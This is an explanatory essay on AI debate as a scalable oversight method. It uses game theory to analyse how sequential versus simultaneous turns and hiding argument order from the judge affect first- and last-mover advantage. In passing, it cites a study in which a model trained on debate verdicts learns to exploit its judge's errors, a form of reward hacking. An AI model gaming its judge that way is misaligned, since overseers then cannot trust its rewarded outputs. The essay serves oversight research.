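# Hiding the order of arguments from a debate judge: what it does to first-mover and last-mover advantage

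## Debate, turn order and the two things that can be hidden

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The judge does not need to be able to find the answer alone. The hope is that following an argument between two experts, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, is much easier than being an expert.

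*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original version of debate as a game. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If both debaters could score well, they might settle on a convincing falsehood together. The method depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper presents this as an empirical claim, which could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a model that practises debate against copies of itself should become more honest, since a lie gives the opponent something easy to attack.

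Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which swings the judge to Alaska, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which swings the judge back. In the idealised game, this continues until one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Practical debates usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, so if the judge is still swinging at the end, the winner may be whoever spoke last. Irving and colleagues regarded such a debate as not working.

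Researchers have since run such debates and, more recently, used them to train models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. AI judges answered questions about the story correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates about little-known science and technology raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate verdicts as the reward when training a model on mathematics problems, and found that the model was slower to learn how to exploit its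 judge's errors. When verdicts are used as rewards, the model also learns from any advantage that comes from turn order alone.

### Sequential and simultaneous turns

The designer of a debate has to decide what each debater may read before writing. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's argument from the same round before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the arguments from earlier rounds. A round can be simultaneous even if a computer generates Alice's text a minute before Bob's, as long as Bob's prompt leaves out Alice's new text. In game theory, Bob's possible situations then form one information set, which is a group of points in a game that the player about to move cannot tell apart.

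The table below shows the holiday debate in both formats, cut to two rounds. That length is realistic, since the debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also have two turns. Those turns are simultaneous, so both sides open without seeing the other's claims. In this example, the traveller is an American with an expired passport.

| Argument | Sequential debate | Simultaneous debate |
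|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | Has seen the question and the two answers. Argues that Alaska needs no passport. | Has seen the question and the two answers. Argues that Alaska needs no passport. |
| Bob, round 1 | Has also seen Alice's round-1 argument. Argues that Bali is warm and that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. | Has seen the question and the two answers. Argues that Bali is warm. |
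| Alice, round 2 | Has seen both round-1 arguments. Argues that the flight leaves in ten days. | Has seen both round-1 arguments. Argues that no passport will arrive before the flight. |
| Bob, round 2 | Has seen both round-1 arguments and Alice's round-2 argument. Argues that the airline will move the flight for free. | Has seen both round-1 arguments. Argues that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. |

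Suppose also that Bob's last claim in the sequential version, about what the airline will do, is false. Alice may know this, but she has no turn left to say so. In the simultaneous version, neither debater sees the other's closing argument before submitting their own, so Alice can't point out that two weeks is too long and Bob can't suggest a later flight.

If Alice speaks first in a sequential debate of *n* rounds, Bob can answer all *n* of her arguments, while she can answer only *n* − 1 of his. With simultaneous turns, each side can answer *n* − 1. Switching from sequential to simultaneous turns therefore removes one of Bob's replies and adds none for Alice, and a single-round simultaneous debate has no replies. A debate can also combine the two formats. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model in which the debaters choose their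 answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing.

### Move order and presentation order

The move order of a debate is the order in which the debaters wrote their arguments, and it determines who could answer whom. The presentation order is the order in which the judge reads them. Even a simultaneous debate, in which nobody moves first, has a presentation order, because one argument has to come first in the transcript.

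Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both sequential and simultaneous debates and put Alice's argument above Bob's in every transcript. This placement showed which debater had seen the other's argument in the sequential debates, but was only a matter of layout in the simultaneous ones. Khan and colleagues ran only simultaneous debates and varied the order of presentation. Each debater read a version of the transcript with its own arguments on top, and AI judges evaluated every debate twice, with the debaters swapped the second time. A single debate was therefore presented in several orders, although neither debater moved first within a round.

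An order-blind judge sees the arguments without learning, or using, which one came first. Shuffling the arguments within each round is enough to blind the judge when turns are simultaneous, but it may not be when they are sequential, because replies reveal the order. Bob's remark about expedited passports makes little sense unless somebody has already brought up passports. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* but swapped the arguments only in the simultaneous one, reasoning that a swapped sequential exchange would be incoherent. Leaving the order out of the judge's instructions is therefore a weak way to hide it. The instructions that Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave their judges did not mention which arguments each debater had seen, but a judge of their sequential debates could probably have worked it out from the text.

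### Four combinations

A debate designer can hide the current argument from the opponent, which changes what the opponent can write. The designer can also hide the order of the arguments from the judge, which changes how the judge can interpret them. Either can be done without the other.

Kenton and colleagues hid neither in their 2026 training runs. A generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, in some runs the generator adds a rebuttal, and the judge reads the pieces in that order. Some rules for deciding a debate require the judge to know the order. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein modelled two informed debaters and an uninformed listener. Under the best rules they found, for some pairs of arguments, whichever comes first wins.

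Hiding the order from the judge while the debaters still see each other's moves requires arguments that carry no trace of their order. Irving and colleagues' first experiment met this condition, perhaps unintentionally. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and made rival claims about which digit it was. They then took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and each could see what the other had revealed. The judge, an image classifier, received only the revealed pixels, with no record of their order. Kovařík and Carey generalised this setup as "feature debate", in which the debaters take turns revealing facts about the world and the judge's final belief depends only on which facts were revealed.

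Khan and colleagues hid both things, as did Carro and colleagues in 2026, with simultaneous writing and swapped presentation. The last combination is a little odd but easy to set up. Alice and Bob submit sealed statements without reading each other's, and the judge sees the time stamps. The judge then knows that Bob wrote second, although Bob had nothing to respond to.

| | Judge knows the move order | Judge does not know the move order |
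|---|---|---|
| **Opponent sees the current argument** | Generator, critic and optional rebuttal, read in sequence, as in the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues | The pixel game of Irving and colleagues; the feature debate of Kovařík and Carey |
| **Opponent does not see the current argument** | Sealed statements with time stamps (a possible protocol) | Simultaneous arguments with swapped presentation, as in Khan and colleagues |

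### Three effects that share a name

"Order advantage" can mean at least three things. One is commitment. If Alice opens with an argument about passports, Bob reads it and has to spend words on passports, so the rest of the debate is about a topic Alice chose. Any gain from this depends on the opponent seeing the move and adapting to it.

Another effect comes from the unanswered last word. Carro and colleagues argued in 2025 that the second debater in a sequential debate gets one more chance to attack and makes the final statement, which the opponent cannot refute. Because of this concern, they used only simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments. The same debater can have both this advantage and the first speaker's advantage from commitment. In the training runs with a rebuttal, for example, the generator opens and closes the debate.

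Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the argument in a given place in the text, whether top or bottom, whatever that argument says. It doesn't depend on the order of moves, so it also occurs in simultaneous debates. Khan and colleagues swapped the debaters because they had found strong biases in their AI judges. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured one position, more so in debate than in the other protocols they tried, but they thought it was enough to randomise which answer came first, without judging each debate a second time.

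Rearranging finished texts and changing who speaks when can have opposite effects. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) distinguish the two in *When Order Matters*, a study of group discussions among models. Earlier work they cite rearranged viewpoints that models had written independently, and the later viewpoints had more influence on the outcome. Xu and colleagues changed the speaking order itself, so that every later contribution changed too, and found that early speakers had more influence.

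### The question and what it takes for granted

If a judge cannot tell which argument came first, does turn order still give a debater an advantage, and do debate protocols need that advantage to work? Put this way, the question assumes that debate has a first-mover advantage and depends on it.

Some recent findings appear to support the first assumption. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of models argue about controversial topics. The model that opened won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side, which they call a first-mover advantage. Xu and colleagues grouped one strong model with two weaker ones. When the two sides started with different answers and the group ended up with one of them, the group's answer was the strong model's 79.8% of the time if the strong model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

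But neither experiment has a judge. In the first, a debater wins by persuading its opponent, and in the second, the debaters decide by majority vote. Opening speakers do well in such settings if the others tend to give way, and language models do tend to give way, as Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold discuss in connection with their own result. A debater in front of a judge loses by conceding, so an advantage that depends on the opponent's concessions would not obviously carry over to judged debate. These percentages are therefore poor evidence for or against a first-mover advantage there.

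The second assumption is easy to confuse with a more plausible one, that debate depends on replies. The 2018 proposal's central claim is about refuting lies, and a debater can hardly refute a statement without having seen it. But Irving and colleagues did not call for an advantage for whoever speaks first. They observed that their game treats the first and second player differently, and that this "could produce a significant first mover advantage or disadvantage", without saying which they expected. They treated an advantage for either speaker as a flaw to be corrected, saying that the effect would be measurable and listing remedies in case it appeared, including simultaneous moves.

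## Game theory: when an unobserved move makes a game simultaneous

The battle of the sexes is game theory's standard example of a game where moving first can help. Alice and Bob want to spend an evening together, and each can go to a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. Alice prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather attend the less preferred concert with the other person than the preferred one alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

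| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

### The first move seen and hidden

Suppose Alice buys her ticket first, can't exchange it, and shows it to Bob. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last choice. If Alice's ticket is for Bach, Bob gets 1 by going to Bach and 0 by going to Stravinsky, so he goes to Bach. If her ticket is for Stravinsky, he gets 2 by joining her and 0 otherwise, so he joins her. Alice can predict this before she buys. She will get 2 if she buys Bach and 1 if she buys Stravinsky, so she buys Bach. If Bob bought first, he would get 2 and Alice would get 1.

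Alice gains because she has committed herself. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with two conditions for this kind of gain. The first mover must be unable to take the move back, and the other player must reliably learn of it.

Now suppose that Alice still buys first but keeps the ticket in her pocket. Bob doesn't know whether she bought Bach or Stravinsky, so his two decision points form a single information set, and he has to make the same choice at both. When he could see the ticket, he had four possible plans: always Bach, always Stravinsky, go where Alice goes, or go where she doesn't. With the ticket hidden, he has only the first two. Alice's advantage depended on the third plan, which Bob can no longer carry out.

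The strategic form of a game is a table of every plan each player could adopt and the payoffs that result. When the ticket is hidden, the strategic form is the table above, which is also the strategic form of a game in which Alice and Bob buy at the same moment. The game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of plans from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both go to Bach in the first, and both go to Stravinsky in the second. In the third, each player randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent. If Alice chooses Bach with probability *p*, Bob expects *p* from Bach and 2(1 − *p*) from Stravinsky, so he is indifferent when *p* = 2/3. By the same reasoning, Bob chooses Stravinsky with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability only 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get from meeting at the other's favourite.

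The table no longer favours Alice. When Bob could see her ticket, a plan to hear Stravinsky whatever she did was an empty threat, because carrying it out after seeing a Bach ticket would have lowered his payoff by 1. With the ticket hidden, he never has to choose knowing that she picked Bach, so his plan is as reasonable as hers. Hammond (2008), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, draws the game with either player going first and the second player unable to see the first player's move, and both versions reduce to the same table.

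This doesn't depend on the payoffs. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, count two games as equivalent if, apart from relabelling, the players have the same plans and the plans lead to the same outcomes. They prove that two operations are enough to turn any game into any equivalent one. One swaps the order of moves players make without seeing each other's, or makes those moves simultaneous. The other merges or splits successive choices by the same player. Showing Bob the ticket is neither operation, and it produces a different game.

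### Whose ignorance matters

Suppose a third person, Carol, will hear tomorrow which concerts Alice and Bob attended but not who bought a ticket first. Alice shows Bob her ticket. Bob still has his four plans and Alice her two, the payoffs are the same, and backward induction again gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. Carol's ignorance doesn't appear in the formal description of the game, because a player has information sets only where that player has a choice, and Carol never has one. If instead Carol watches Alice buy her ticket but Bob doesn't see it, the game is equivalent to a simultaneous one, even though Carol knows the order.

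An unobserved move makes a game simultaneous only if the second player doesn't see the first player's move and the first player knows this. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) analyses a game in which two players each demand a share of a sum, say 100 points, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than that. If the second player sees the first demand, the first player can ask for 99 or 100 and leave the other almost nothing. If the second player publicly refuses to look, Poulsen and Roos predict an even split, assuming that players who can't see each other's demands settle on the obvious division. A secret refusal achieves nothing, because the first player doesn't know about it and so can't adjust the demand.

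In a sequential debate, the second debater, Bob, responds to Alice's argument. In a simultaneous debate, he can't see her argument, so his text can't depend on what she wrote. He may guess her argument correctly, especially if he is a copy of the same model. But his guess doesn't change when her argument does, so she can't influence his text by changing hers, and he can't answer points he didn't expect.

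Hiding the order from the judge doesn't change Bob's prompt. He still reads Alice's argument, so his reply can depend on what she said. If the judge was already following a fixed rule that ignores order, as in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, hiding the order changes neither the debaters' options nor their chances of winning.

### The judge as a third player

Unlike Carol, who is a bystander, a judge decides who wins and may read the same two arguments differently depending on which came first. The best case for thinking that an order-blind judge changes the game starts by treating the judge as a player who moves last. Glazer and Rubinstein do this in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, using a small model in which we can see exactly what changes.

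In the model, a question has five aspects, and each is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob, independently of the others. The right verdict goes to whoever has the majority. Only the debaters know at the start whom each aspect favours. Alice reveals one aspect that favours her, and Bob, having seen it, reveals one that favours him. Neither can lie. The aspects can fall in 32 ways, and under the best rules the judge gets only three of them wrong. The table shows who wins each exchange under one of these rules. The opener is whoever reveals an aspect first, here Alice.

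| | Reply: aspect 1 | Reply: aspect 2 | Reply: aspect 3 | Reply: aspect 4 | Reply: aspect 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening: aspect 1** | – | Replier | Opener | Opener | Opener |
| **Opening: aspect 2** | Opener | – | Replier | Opener | Replier |
| **Opening: aspect 3** | Opener | Opener | – | Replier | Opener |
| **Opening: aspect 4** | Opener | Replier | Opener | – | Replier |
| **Opening: aspect 5** | Replier | Opener | Opener | Replier | – |

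Although all the aspects count equally, a reply with aspect 2 defeats aspect 1 and a reply with aspect 3 doesn't, because the judge also learns from the reply that Bob didn't make. If Alice opens with aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3, the judge can infer that aspect 2 favours Alice, because Bob would have used it if he could. Alice then has two aspects and Bob has one. She has the majority in three of the four ways the last two could fall, so ruling for her is sensible. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this holds for the whole rule, so a judge who was free to ignore it at the end of the debate would have no reason to.

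A coin toss now decides who opens, and the judge applies the same rule to whoever that is. If Bob opens with aspect 3 and Alice replies with aspect 1, Bob wins, because only aspect 4 would have defeated his opening. The judge has heard the same two facts from the same two people as before but reaches the opposite verdict.

A judge who knows the order has a separate information set for each of these exchanges:

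- Alice reveals aspect 1, then Bob reveals aspect 3.
- Bob reveals aspect 3, then Alice reveals aspect 1.

Hiding the order merges the two sets, so the judge has to give the same verdict in both. The same goes for any other pair of exchanges that differ only in who spoke first. No other sets merge, so the judge can still tell apart exchanges with different contents, and the second debater still reads the opening argument before replying. Even sets that differ only in speaking order would stay separate if the judge knew that Alice always opened, or if the wording of a reply revealed the order.

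The merger can change what the debaters want to do. When the judge knew the order, whoever opened won the exchange of aspects 1 and 3. Now the judge must give the same verdict for both orders. If it goes to Alice, she can win by answering Bob's aspect 3 with aspect 1, and if it goes to Bob, he can win by answering her aspect 1 with aspect 3. Suppose the debaters at first keep the strategies they used when the judge knew the order. This pair of arguments then comes up in seven equally likely situations. Alice deserves to win in four of them, so the judge should rule for her. That gives Bob a reason not to open with aspect 3 when he knows that aspect 1 favours Alice.

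Under this rule, the opener also wins when aspect 1 is argued against aspect 4, and when aspect 3 is argued against aspect 5, whichever debater holds which. When aspects 4 and 5 are argued against each other, the replier wins in both orders, so a judge who can't see the order takes a winning reply away. But on balance, hiding the order has to give the replier more winning replies than the best rules do. There are 20 ways to pair an aspect of Alice's with a different aspect of Bob's. If the judge gives each pairing one verdict, the replier wins it in exactly one of the two orders, which makes 20 winning replies across both orders. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof implies that the best rules allow at most eight in each order, or 16 in total, so an order-blind judge can't use the best rule in both orders.

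So hiding the order from a judge who pays attention to it can change how much a reply is worth. But the second debater can still reply, and in this model the change hurts the opener. A designer who hid the order to remove the advantage of speaking last would increase it. Hiding the arguments from the debaters instead makes their moves simultaneous, and Glazer and Rubinstein found in their 2001 paper that this raises the smallest possible number of mistakes from three to five. Bob can no longer choose his argument in response to Alice's, so the judge learns less from what he leaves out.

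### When the second player only partly sees the move

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a case between the visible ticket and the hidden one, in which the second player sees the first move with a little noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example using the payoffs below, with the leader's payoff listed first. S stands for Stackelberg, an economist who modelled firms choosing their output in sequence, and C for Cournot, who modelled them choosing at the same time.

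| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is also C, so both choose C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move first, they match it, because the best response to S is S. The leader can then get 5 by choosing S. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it and chooses the best response.

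Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is correct 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to choose S, the follower would treat a signal of C as a mistake and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C without changing the follower's behaviour and get 6 instead of 5, so a sure choice of S can't be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which both play C. The same reasoning works for any amount of noise, however small. Huck and Müller state the general result that the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game, provided the follower always has a single best response. In the battle of the sexes, a slightly unreliable view of Alice's ticket would therefore bring back the equilibrium in which both go to Stravinsky.

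Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. With a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader plays S with probability 0.99, and the follower plays S after every S signal and about 49% of C signals. The leader plays C just often enough that a C signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, which leaves the follower indifferent between S and C. The leader expects about 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy calculated that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

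Results differ on which equilibrium to expect. The selection theory that van Damme and Hurkens propose picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome, and Huck and Müller's experimental subjects also ended up close to that outcome. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied players who adapt over time and found that many learning and evolutionary processes lead to the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. This is probably the closer comparison for debaters who learn by playing each other. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, except for special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one backward-induction outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives small noise.

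Like noise, a cost of observing the leader's action can eliminate the value of commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must incur even a small cost to observe that action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower couldn't observe it. Commitment regains its value if the players are imperfectly rational.

In a sequential AI debate, the second debater, Bob, usually reads Alice's opening argument word for word, so Bagwell's problem wouldn't normally arise. It could matter in a protocol that gave Bob only a summary or a shortened version of her argument. A judge's uncertainty about who wrote first doesn't raise the same problem, because it doesn't change what Bob sees of Alice's argument.

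### Can a fully hidden move still help?

Some theorists think that moving first can be an advantage even if the other player doesn't see the move. Hammond imagines that Alice can talk to Bob after she buys her ticket and before he buys his. She would most like to tell him that she has bought a ticket for Bach and that he should too, and if he believes her, he will. Both can work this out in advance, so Bob chooses Bach even if she says nothing. People seem inclined to play this way, since Muller and Sadanand (2003), in *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games*, found that knowing the order of play alone moved people's choices towards those they made when the first move was visible.

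Hammond also shows that the argument often fails. A firm that chooses its output first would like its rival to believe it has chosen the Stackelberg leader's quantity. But if the rival believed this and adjusted its own output, the firm would have done better with a different quantity, so the rival has no reason to believe it.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, make a more general challenge. They note that an unseen move is equivalent to a simultaneous one only if it is common knowledge that nobody will see it, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that Bob can't see Alice's ticket and both know this, but Bob thinks Alice believes everyone takes it for granted that he can. He then expects her to buy Bach, so he buys Bach too. If Alice knows he thinks this, she also buys Bach.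 However many levels of "I know that you know" they share about the ticket being hidden, they both still choose Bach if there is a doubt of this kind at a higher level.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that this is typical when the players agree that Alice can't see Bob's move but may be unsure, at some level of reasoning about each other's beliefs, whether he can see hers. In a broad class of games, almost every pattern of beliefs then leads to the equilibrium Alice likes best, whether or not Bob actually sees her move. A designer who wants a debate to be properly simultaneous should therefore hide the arguments and also tell both debaters what each will see.

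### Where the comparison with debate breaks down

The battle of the sexes rewards coordination, so Alice can gain by letting Bob see her Bach ticket, since he would rather join her than spend the evening alone. If Alice and Bob are debaters instead, their game is zero-sum. Bob never benefits from going along with Alice's plan, and letting him see her move may harm her. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Whoever has to show their coin first loses, and Hammond gives this as a case in which the first mover gains from concealment. We can therefore use the concert example to identify which moves in a debate are equivalent to simultaneous ones, but not which debater benefits from the order.

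The arguments for an advantage from a hidden first move are also much weaker in zero-sum games. They depend on players reaching the equilibrium that suits the first mover when there are several. In a zero-sum game with a finite number of plans, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, so none is better for the first mover. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's results cover zero-sum games that have a pure equilibrium, and there the players get the equilibrium payoffs and the first mover gains nothing extra.

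Coordination matters again once the judge is a player, because the debaters and the judge need a shared understanding of what a reply means. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better, with one expert report for each weekday. The opponent has cited Tuesday's report, and the student has time to cite either Wednesday's or Thursday's, which are equally informative. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Citing Thursday's might suggest that Wednesday's was unfavourable to the student. A judge who sees the reports for Tuesday and Thursday without knowing which came first can't tell which debater skipped Wednesday's.

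## Game theory: who gains from turn order in a zero-sum debate

In matching pennies, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can always win. The advantage is less extreme in most zero-sum games, but in any single exchange where the result depends only on the two moves, a player who has seen the other's move does at least as well as in simultaneous play. This applies to any one-exchange debate whose judge ignores the order of the arguments.

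### Max-min and min-max

Suppose Alice makes one argument, *x*, and Bob makes one argument, *y*. The judge's degree of belief in Alice's answer is then *B*(*x*, *y*), a number from 0 to 1 that Alice wants to raise and Bob wants to lower.

If Alice goes first, Bob reads her argument and picks the reply that lowers the belief most. She should therefore choose the argument whose worst case is best for her. Game theorists call the result the max-min, because it is the maximum over *x* of the minimum over *y*. If Bob goes first, Alice picks the reply that raises the belief most, so he should choose the argument that leaves her the least room. That result is the min-max. Three steps show that the max-min is never larger than the min-max:

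1. Take any argument *x* of Alice's and any argument *y* of Bob's. The lowest belief Bob can produce against *x* is no higher than *B*(*x*, *y*), because *y* is one of his possible replies.
2. The highest belief Alice can produce against *y* is no lower than *B*(*x*, *y*), because *x* is one of her possible replies.
3. So the lowest belief against *x* is never higher than the highest belief against *y*. This is true of every pair, including the *x* Alice would choose if she went first and the *y* Bob would choose if he did.

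Optimisation lectures on MIT OpenCourseWare list zero-sum games among the important uses of this inequality and say the key question is when its two sides are equal.

Simultaneous play gives each debater a result between those of going first and going second. Each may gain by choosing at random, so that the other can't predict the argument. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, *v*. Alice can randomise so that the judge's belief averages at least *v* whatever Bob does, and Bob can randomise so that it averages at most *v* whatever Alice does. If Bob reads Alice's argument before he writes, he can still randomise as before, which keeps the average at *v* or below, and sometimes he will find a better reply. Likewise, if Alice goes second, she can keep the average at *v* or above and sometimes raise it further.

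This reasoning assumes that the second debater can ignore what they have read. A model that defers to its opponent may fail to do so, but that is the model's mistake, not an advantage the rules give the first debater.

### A judge who ignores order

The table below applies this to the holiday debate, using invented numbers for the judge's final belief that Alaska is the better choice. Each of Bob's arguments answers one of Alice's well and the other poorly.

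| | Bob: hotels in Bali are cheap | Bob: a new passport takes only two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: your passport has expired** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Alice: flights to Bali are expensive** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If Alice goes first and brings up the passport, Bob replies that a new one takes two weeks, and the judge's belief ends at 0.4. If she brings up flights, he replies with hotels, and it ends at 0.3. So she brings up the passport.

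If Bob goes first and mentions hotels, Alice replies with the passport and gets 0.8. If he says that a new passport takes two weeks, she talks about flights instead and gets 0.7. Bob prefers to open with the passport because the debate is zero-sum, so a lower payoff for Alice is better for him.

If they write simultaneously, Alice does best by choosing between her two arguments with a fair coin toss. The belief then averages 0.55 whichever argument Bob uses. Bob can keep the average from exceeding 0.55 by mentioning hotels three-eighths of the time.

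This judge already ignores order. An expired passport and a two-week wait lead to a belief of 0.4 whether Alice or Bob wrote first, and the other three pairs also give the same belief in either order. Shuffling the arguments before the judge reads them would therefore leave every number in the table unchanged. The final belief would still be 0.4 if Alice went first and 0.7 if Bob did, a gap of 0.3. If the judge picks whichever side has a belief above one half, the second debater wins either way.

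Hiding the debaters' arguments from each other until both have chosen does close the gap, since there is then only one result, 0.55. Bob can know that Alice will toss a coin to choose her argument without hurting her, as long as he doesn't read that argument before choosing his own. Simultaneous turns therefore protect even copies of one model, provided neither can predict the other's actual choice.

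The gap also disappears when neither side has a reason to adapt. Suppose the judge cares little about the price of flights, so the 0.7 in the table becomes 0.35. The passport is now Alice's better argument whatever Bob says. She uses it, Bob argues that a new passport takes two weeks, and the judge's belief ends at 0.4 whether Alice speaks first, Bob speaks first, or they speak simultaneously.

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which following the rules honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for each debater. According to the paper, training is much more stable and tractable when it aims at such an equilibrium than at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first. A strategy in this protocol is a plan for the whole debate, and Bob can choose his without guessing Alice's. He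 still needs to see her claims to carry it out, because his plan includes finding the flawed part of an incorrect claim.

### The rules of feature debate

Real debates have more than one exchange, and the debaters choose their answers as well as their arguments. Kovařík and Carey's feature debate includes both, and is still simple enough to solve. It works as follows:

1. The world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The debaters know every value. The judge knows only how probable each possible world is.
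2. The question asks for a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, the correct number is 1 or 0.
3. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, and may choose the same one.
4. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns, with *N* turns each, and on each turn reveal one feature that neither has revealed yet.
5. The judge's final belief is the average correct answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
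6. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's belief minus their own distance from it. The debate adopts the answer with the higher score.

The model leaves out lying. Kovařík and Carey reason that lying wouldn't help a debater, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. Their judge also naively treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them to win an argument and, unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's judge, draws no conclusions from what a debater leaves out. The judge's belief depends only on which features the debaters have revealed, so the order doesn't affect it.

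Kovařík and Carey describe a kind of question that is hard to debate because it contains unlikely problems with equally unlikely fixes. For example, the question might be whether a traveller will reach Alaska on Friday. There are two possible problems, each with one possible fix. The traveller may have lost their driving licence, but may be carrying a second form of ID. The airline may have cancelled the flight, but the traveller may also hold a ticket for another flight that day. The judge gives each of these four possibilities a 1% chance, independently of the others. In reality all four are true, so the correct answer is 1. Suppose Alice has given a higher answer than Bob, so she wants the judge's belief to go up.

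| Turns each | Who argues last | What the debaters reveal | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Alice reveals the second ID, then Bob reveals the cancelled flight | 0.01 |
| 1 | Alice | Bob reveals the lost licence, then Alice reveals the second ID | 0.99 |
| 2 | Either | Alice reveals the second ID and the second ticket, whatever Bob reveals | 1 |

If each debater has one turn and Alice argues first, she can deal with only one problem, and Bob then raises the other. If she argues last, she sees which problem he raises and reveals the fix for it. The facts and the judge's way of weighing them are the same in both debates.

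For a debate of any length, let *L* be the final belief when the debater who wants it high argues first, and *H* the final belief when the debater who wants it low argues first. In both cases, both debaters argue as well as possible. Each is a nested version of the values above, with one "max" or "min" for each turn:

- *L* = max min … max min of the final belief
- *H* = min max … min max of the final belief

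In the example, *L* is 0.01 and *H* is 0.99 with one turn each. With two turns each, both are 1.

### Stealing the first debater's plan

*L* is never higher than *H*, however many turns there are. Kovařík and Carey derive this from the max-min inequality. Irving and colleagues had already made a similar point about their pixel game, using a strategy-stealing argument. A debater with a plan that wins when moving first can also win when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest move on each turn.

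Suppose each debater reveals two pixels and Alice has a plan that wins when she opens. This time Bob opens:

1. Bob reveals a pixel. Alice ignores it and reveals the pixel with which her plan begins.
2. Bob reveals another pixel. Alice ignores this one too, and acts as if his first pixel had been his reply to her opening. She reveals whatever her plan says to do next.
3. The debate is over. Alice can now count Bob's second pixel as his reply to her second.

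The judge sees the same four pixels as in a debate that Alice opened and won, so she wins this one too. If Bob has already revealed the pixel her plan calls for, she reveals any other pixel and treats it as his reply, which works because the judge doesn't know who revealed which pixel.

So the proof relies on the judge not knowing the order. If the judge gave extra weight to whichever pixel came first, the same four pixels could lead to different verdicts, as the same two aspects can in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. Alice's borrowed plan might then fail. When the judge doesn't know the order and both debaters have the same moves available, going second is never a disadvantage.

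The argument doesn't establish how much going second helps, and it may not help at all. In Irving and colleagues' experiments, the honest program won noticeably more often when it moved second.

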